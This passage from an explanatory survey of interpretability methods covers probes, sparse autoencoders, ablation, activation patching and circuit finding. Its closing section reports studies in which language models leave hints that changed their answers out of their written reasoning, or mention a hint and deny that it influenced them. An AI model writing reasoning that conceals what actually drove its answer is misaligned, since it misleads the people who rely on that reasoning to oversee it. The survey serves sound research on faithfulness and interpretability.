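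*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag, so the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a type of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there indicated the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Activations that identify the word contain most of what the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short an encoding of the labels can be, given the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the probe as well as its accuracy, and it doesn't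 require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The measure was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone did not explain their scores.

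These controls help establish that the information is in the activations and not just in the probe. A probe could pass all of them and still find information that the network does not use.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a task that a certain property couldn't help them solve, then probed them for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the models choose an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

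A probe then had to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing scores 50%. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.79% when the network had been trained on past tense alone and 82.93% when it had been trained on mixed tenses. The scores for telling singular from plural subjects were also close, at 78.81% and 79.53%.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with, which were produced by earlier training on other text. When a similar network started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense could have helped.

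They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at a later position in a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect it considerably better than chance even though it didn't affect the answer. The probe did less well on networks with smaller hidden layers, which have less room for irrelevant information.

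The experiment with tense shows that a probe gets nearly the same score whether or not tense is useful for the model's task. By the law of likelihood, such a score hardly favours either the hypothesis that a model uses tense or the hypothesis that it ignores it. The experiment doesn't prove, however, that the model trained on mixed tenses ignores tense.

### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, deleting it from the activations should damage the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction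 layer.

Deleting any directions might do damage, so they also removed equally many random ones. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
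| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Information about where a phrase starts was easy to decode, but removing it did not hurt the model's predictions. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt predictions, though six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

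In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.5%. Phrase starts may therefore matter a little after all. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the prediction layer, so earlier layers may already have used it.

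The OR network shows why the random control matters. A linear probe for XOR relies on the direction (1, −2). Removing this direction from the state (1, 0) leaves (0.8, 0.4), which lowers the output from 1 to 0.4 even though the output layer ignores the difference between one active input and two. The output falls because the removed direction overlaps with the one that the output layer reads. Removing a random direction lowers the output to 0.5 on average for each of the three inputs that should give 1, while removing the XOR direction doesn't change the output for the input (1, 1). Random removal therefore does at least as much damage overall, so under Elazar and colleagues' rule the drop is correctly not counted as evidence that the network uses XOR.

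Their second control checks whether the procedure removed only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained the last step and looked at whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy reached 92.7% for the detailed part of speech, close to the original, but only 73.8% for grammatical relations between words. In that case the procedure had removed other information too, as expected after deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions.

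*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this procedure with two more precise ways of removing information. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, so the original procedure provided no evidence that the information was used. This didn't happen with either newer method, and models also recovered better from those methods when given the correct labels. All of these methods remove only what a linear probe could find, so a network might still use the same information in a nonlinear form.

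Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an object's category can be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. The corresponding mistake with neural networks is to report that a network computes a concept because the concept can be decoded from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes this as a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed.

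Probes still have uses. Ravichander and colleagues point out that engineers often pass a model's activations to another system, which can use any information in them, however it got there. They also consider a negative result more meaningful than a positive one. If a property isn't in the activations, later layers can't use it, though a linear probe may miss a property that is present in another form.

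### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for properties chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features, which researchers then interpret. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have units, where each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few are active at once.

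A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to copy one layer's activations, x, through a much wider hidden layer. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it first computes a list of numbers f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wenc x + benc)

x̂ = Wdec f + bdec

The entries of f are called latents. Each latent has a direction, a column of Wdec, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. In a common version, training minimises

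‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to 0 for any given input. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Neither term involves the network's output or the meaning of a latent.

For the hidden layer of the OR network, two latents are enough. Let f1 = ReLU(h1 − 2h2) with direction (1, 0), and f2 = ReLU(h2) with direction (2, 1). The state (1, 0) activates only f1 and the state (2, 1) activates only f2, and both reconstructions are exact. Using h1 and h2 as latents would also give exact reconstructions, but both would be active on the input (1, 1), so this solution is less sparse.

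The labels come later, when a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. To score a label, another run of a language model uses it to predict where the latent is active. The label "exactly one input is 1" would get a perfect score for f1.

A high score is evidence that the latent is active where the label applies. It does not establish whether training taught the network this feature, whether the feature is a basic unit of the network's computation, or whether the output depends on it.

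### Labelled features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each latent and then judged whether marked words in a text activated that latent.

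In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar. Scores were close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random input vector. A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector every time, so a latent can reliably detect that word, and its label can be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify sparse structure already in the text.

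A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature was learned. Other measures distinguish trained models from random ones better. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that average label scores can't confirm it. They also cite two results in which training made a clear difference, one for single-layer transformers and one for models trained on chess games.

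Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions, they fixed the latents' directions, or the weights that determine when latents are active, at random values. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones on standard tests:

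| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of the restricted versions were less random than others. The one with limited movement allowed each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning when there are tens of thousands of latents. But the last row is still a problem for the view that successful editing proves an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

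Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200. Autoencoders can therefore find the true features under favourable conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have found them.

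### Is there one correct list of features?

Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They counted a latent in the larger one as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

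One autoencoder had 1,536 latents, 657 of which were missing from a smaller autoencoder with 768 latents. One of the missing latents responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the missing latents to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information that it had lacked.

That is 43% of the larger autoencoder's latents. An earlier post by two of the same researchers, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), gives a general figure of 35%, and *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites the finding as about a third. The share depends on the sizes compared and on the 0.7 threshold, which the post calls somewhat arbitrary.

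Larger autoencoders may also merge features instead of separating them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents could represent them all, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution even though "blue square" is a combination of simpler features.

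To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a first one. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given labels for the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so they left much of what distinguishes the latents unexplained.

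Lin and Liu conclude that without a canonical list, the decomposition is arbitrary and attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. This seems too strong. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of the latents had a close match. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between training runs, but the larger subspaces that groups of features occupied were reproducible. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for building a detector or editing a model, but a claim that a particular latent is one of the network's own units needs further evidence.

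Testing whether the output depends on a latent requires changing the latent, for example by setting it to 0. In the OR network, setting f1 to 0 at the input (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0, so f1 contributes to the output. But the output equals f1 + f2, which gives both latents equal weight, so it is the same whether one input is active or both are. An analyst who reported that the network relies on XOR would therefore be wrong, even though the label "exactly one input is 1" is accurate for f1 and setting f1 to 0 changes the output.

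## What changing a network's internal state can show

Researchers test whether an output depends on some part of a network by changing that part while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. This can support claims that decoding can't. But the result holds only for the change they made, and many changes put the network in a state it never enters on its own.

### Ablation, patching and steering

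*Ablation* removes a part, most simply by setting its activation to 0. In the small OR network at (1, 1), the hidden state (h1, h2) is (2, 1) and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Setting h1 to 0 gives −1, and setting h2 to 0 gives 2. No binary or fractional input produces either output, because h1 − h2 always lies between 0 and 1 in normal operation. The two results show that the output layer uses both units and gives them opposite signs, but they describe its response to hidden states, (0, 1) and (2, 0), that no input produces.

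*Activation patching* copies an activation from a different run instead of setting it to 0. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one part with the saved one.

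If the answer is "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the copied part matters for the answer. Researchers repeat this for every part of interest and plot the effects.

Copying real activations can still produce an unrealistic state. If we copy h1 = 1 from the OR network's run on (1, 0) into its run on (1, 1), the hidden state becomes (1, 1) and the output falls to 0. Both values occur in normal runs, but never together. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single units between enough runs will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the units. They also measured shifts away from natural states in three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders.

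*Steering* adds a vector to the activations. This vector can be the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs. In the OR network, the average hidden state is (4/3, 1/3) for the three inputs with output 1 and (0, 0) for the input with output 0. Adding the difference to (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding it twice gives 2. The steering was bound to work, because the output is a fixed weighted sum of the hidden units and the two groups' average outputs differ by 1. Its success is therefore not evidence about what h1 or h2 does.

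### Testing a proposed algorithm

An *interchange intervention* is a patch that tests whether a network implements a specific algorithm. The researcher pairs a variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and picks a base input and a source input. The researcher then runs both the algorithm and the network on the base input, but sets the variable and the part to the values they take on the source input. If the pairing is right, the two outputs should match. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions in which they match.

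Suppose someone proposes that h1 stores whether at least one input is 1, and that the network simply outputs this. After h1 is copied, the algorithm predicts the output that the source input would have had. The network gives the following outputs:

| Base input | h1 from (0, 0) | h1 from (0, 1) or (1, 0) | h1 from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
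| Algorithm's prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network matches the prediction exactly for 10 of the 16 pairs of base and source (62.5%). Studies of language models usually check only which answer the model scores highest. If we similarly treat outputs above 0.5 as 1 and all others as 0, the accuracy rises to 14 out of 16 (87.5%). But the proposal is still wrong, because h1 counts the active inputs and h2 corrects the count. The only two remaining mismatches come from copying h1 from (0, 1) or (1, 0) into (1, 1), so a test set without those pairs would give an accuracy of 100%.

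A perfect score can also be trivial. If we pair "at least one input is 1" with the whole hidden layer, all 16 tests succeed, because copying the whole layer always copies the source's output. The tests don't show how the layer computes that output. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes an algorithm with 100% accuracy as a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed.

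In a large network, a variable may be spread over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a direction in activation space until copying the activations along it makes the network's output follow the algorithm.

### Relevance, role and mechanism

If intervening on part of a network changes the output, that shows the part matters. In their five principles for inferring mechanisms, Hu and colleagues distinguish this claim from claims about what the part does and about how several parts work together. Each claim needs its own experiments.

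Zeroing h1 is enough to show that h1 matters to the OR network. Showing that it acts as a count also requires its activations, which equal the number of inputs that are 1, and the patches in the table, where each extra unit of h1 raises the output by 1 for every base input. Showing how h1 and h2 work together requires changing both at once. Copying h1 alone from (1, 0) into (1, 1) gives an output of 0, copying h2 alone gives 2, and copying both gives 1. The change in h2 exactly cancels the effect of the change in h1, as it should if h2 corrects the count.

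Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers silenced one half of a brain region, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half would not have shown.

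Standard scores can obscure a part's role. Barez and colleagues define necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, which is the fraction of performance lost. If we measure performance by the output at (1, 1), h1 has a necessity of 1 − (−1)/1 = 2 and h2 has a necessity of 1 − 2/1 = −1. The negative score implies that h2 harms performance, even though the network gives the wrong answer without it. This happens because the measure treats a higher output as better, when the correct output is exactly 1.

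### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known positive case is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this connection, or it could first work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

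The model's own units are hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model* to imitate it. The replacement uses 30 million sparsely active features in place of the units in the model's MLP (feedforward) layers. It takes its attention weights from the original model, and for each prompt it adds correction terms, called error nodes, wherever its activations differ from the original's. They labelled the features and traced how the features influence each other. The resulting graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

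They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. They also replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

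This result would be surprising if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. It is also more specific evidence than an ablation gives, because the hypothesis predicted which wrong answer would appear. The "California" features could instead promote the word "Sacramento" whatever the question is. The suppression tests make this less likely, since they suggest the request for a capital has its own effect on the answer. Activating "California" in a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital would test that possibility more directly.

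The features belong to the replacement model, but the original model produces the answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this gives the test some independence, because a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. But they think this only reduces the problem, because the researchers still used the replacement's features to choose what to change. The experiment shows that changing certain directions in the original has the predicted effect on its answer, but not that these features are the original's own units or that every connection in the graph exists in the original.

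The experimental method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. However, the interventions that produce these changes are strong. Suppression sets features to a negative multiple of their normal value, and Grant and colleagues note that some feature values were multiplied by up to 15. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger changes when they swapped in a place that wasn't a US state, and suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

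The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The Dallas case is good evidence that the model represents a U.S. state on the way to this answer. It doesn't show how often the model reasons like this or how much the shortcut contributes to the answer.

### Self-repair

Ablation can underestimate a part's contribution because other parts compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. The paper raises the question of whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that take over when that layer is disabled.

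One can measure this compensation by comparing a part's direct contribution to a word's score with how much the score falls when the part is removed. For example, if an attention head directly adds 2 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later parts have made up 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for each attention head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, and for heads in models of other sizes and families. It focused on the 2% of tokens where a head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the parts after them made up some of the loss.

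A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant in the intact network. A large effect can also overstate what the part itself contributes. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region stopped normal singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only temporary problems. Singing stopped at once because the sudden change disrupted circuits further along.

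### Choosing the corrupted input

The result of a patch also depends on the run used for comparison. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of key words, while others replace the words, for example "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, copying activations in five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence of where the model processes facts. With swapped words, this peak was hardly noticeable. When they varied the number of layers copied at a time, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

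Zhang and Nanda also tested a task with a known circuit. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found attention heads that detect the repeated name, others that signal which name to avoid, and "name movers" that copy the remaining name into the answer. When they measured effects on the probability of the right name, Zhang and Nanda found three of the four heads that signal which name to avoid by swapping words, and two by adding noise. Adding noise also found one of the two main heads that detect repetition, while swapping words found neither.

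Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a word swap, they behaved the same way with the names reversed. After noise, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that signal which name to avoid recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise.

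The results also depend on which names researchers change and whether they copy layers together. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed both names at the start of the sentence. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments trace different information. Copying several MLP layers together produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects.

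Measuring success by the probability of the right answer can hide parts of the network that work against that answer. If a corrupted prompt has already lowered the probability of the right name to 0.03, such a part can't lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping words where possible and measuring the *logit difference*, the gap between the scores of two answers before the model converts them to probabilities.

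### Dormant pathways

Patching a learned direction has a problem of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

y = 2b + c

In a normal run, a and c equal x, b is 0, and the output, 2b + c, equals x. The unit a is *disconnected* because the output ignores it, and b is *dormant* because it could affect the output but never varies. Suppose we copy part of the hidden state from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Copying c changes the output to 5, as expected. Copying the direction that mixes a and b equally also changes the output to 5, because the difference in a between the two runs activates b, and the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). Someone who saw only the output could conclude that this direction carries x to the output,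 although neither a nor b does so in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using the task with two names. They used DAS to find two directions encoding which name comes first, one in the eighth MLP layer and one in the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong name. On average, a reduction of 100% means the two names score equally, and a reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher.

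| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Changing the whole MLP layer slightly increased the preference, yet changing one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. Such parts are easy to find because the layer converts 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all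 of its effect under the same test, and they treat it as a success.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion". They applied the same test to c, the genuine direction in the three-unit network. When they removed c's disconnected part, patching c gave 1.8 instead of 5, so c would also count as an illusion under this test.

Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and this calculation depends on whether one rescales it. Wu and colleagues patched with the shorter vector, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch with vectors of length 1. After rescaling, the remainders of c and of the misleading direction both give the full 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the genuine one. The test fails to distinguish the two directions either way, because this network has only one output and everything connected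 to it lies along a single direction. The MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the objection doesn't automatically apply to it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small example, since one can redescribe its hidden layer so that the misleading direction takes the role of c.

Wu and colleagues also objected to the experiments. Because the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, they interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure. A measure based on preference can show a large effect even when the answers stay the same. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to the same task, so three parts with effects of this size could together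 change the answer. In a further experiment on facts, they had trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, which Wu and colleagues consider too little to learn anything that generalises.

The two groups dispute the word, but their results agree about this MLP layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, got an accuracy of 4% for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The 46.7% is a real effect of the patch, but it should not be reported as the layer's contribution in normal runs. Researchers can detect the discrepancy by patching the whole layer as well as the direction.

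### When a part has more effect than the whole

This comparison is also useful in cases without dormant pathways. Copying the OR network's whole hidden layer from (0, 0) into (1, 1) changes the output by −1. Copying h1 alone changes it by −2, and copying h2 alone changes it by +1. Copying h1 has twice the effect of copying the whole layer only because copying h2 as well cancels half of that effect.

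Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a network's state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. This holds for any network, as long as the changes are small enough for it to respond almost linearly. Under that condition, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect selects such parts.

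Directions found by DAS typically score two to three times as high as copying the whole state on CausalGym, a set of grammatical tests for language models. Using film reviews and the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied states just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. A learned direction had three times that effect. They then changed only the training goal, so that the direction had to match the effect of changing the input instead of exceeding it. This removed most of the excess across 14 models, which shows that it came largely from the training goal.

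By this standard, the effect is inflated even in Makelov and colleagues' success case, since the learned direction removed 140.7% of the preference and copying the whole residual stream removed only 123.6%. A direction they calculated from the gradient of the name movers' attention removed 111.5%. It flipped fewer answers, but its effect doesn't exceed that of copying the whole state.

Comparing a part with the whole still doesn't show which pathway produced an effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but interventions could activate them. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range.

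One safeguard is to check how far the altered state lies from normal ones, but on this task the check did worse than chance with the two most common distance measures, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal states. Grant and colleagues also point out that unusual states can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Liu and Chen did better by forcing later units back into their normal range and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when single units had left their range, but not reliably when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

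In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This suggests that interventions rarely work through such pathways here, although the check could have missed unusual combinations. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on one task involving singular and plural verbs, but in that test Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine.

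### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers combine many interventions to find a circuit. One automated method starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the activation on one connection at a time and deleting the connection if the effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else receives activations from a corrupted run. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour.

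The result of changing a network's internal state depends on the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which the circuits found by a popular method changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased. If paraphrasing doesn't change the model's behaviour, either the model uses different parts for different wordings or the method is picking up incidental features of the prompts.

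Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how consistent a part's effect is across paraphrases. They define consistency as 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to its average square. If removing a part changes a score by 3 for one wording and by 1 for another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 5, so the consistency is 0.8. If the effects are 3 and −3, the consistency is 0.

Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. They delete examples at random, run any circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A part counts as in the circuit if the method includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if the method excludes it equally often. Otherwise the procedure makes no decision. If each example is deleted with probability p, they prove that a decision stays the same, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, after any r additions,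 deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this gives r = 5. Deleting only half of the examples at the same threshold gives r = 0. A useful guarantee therefore requires a method that returns nearly the same circuit from small random samples.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on two kinds of image classifier and on GPT-2. The certified circuits were up to 80% smaller than ordinary ones and up to 56% more accurate at reproducing the behaviour. For an African crocodile, the procedure kept units that respond to teeth and left out unstable ones that respond to birds. This suggests some of the instability came from accidental features of the examples.

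The guarantee doesn't cover Méloux and colleagues' experiment, because paraphrasing a whole set of prompts replaces every example rather than five. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, since a method that ignored the network and always returned the same list of parts would meet the guarantee for any number of changes.

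## Explanations in words

A circuit or a feature explains nothing to most people until someone puts it into words. Language models can write such explanations themselves in three ways, and each kind of text needs a different connection to the prediction before it counts as evidence.

Many language models write out reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. The reasoning explains the answer to the extent that the answer depends on the written steps and those steps include everything that mattered.

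An *account given afterwards*, such as a reply to "why did you say that?", cannot have affected the answer. It is evidence of how the model reached the answer only if the process that produced the answer also shapes the account. The model could instead reread the conversation and give a reason that seems likely, as an outsider would.

A *description of an activation* comes from a second model that researchers train to turn activations into sentences. This model receives the activation directly. But to explain a prediction, its description must correctly state both what information the activation contains and what the activation contributes to the output.

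### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B with the hint and another option without it, the hint changed the answer, and reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than size did. The content of the hint matters too. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged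 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These rates also depend on what counts as a mention. On the same 10,276 cases, Young got an overall rate of 69.7% with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another. For hints about someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a model's output might include the hint that a professor favours B, then a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, and then the answer B. This output mentions the hint but denies its influence, so two classifiers can reasonably label it differently.

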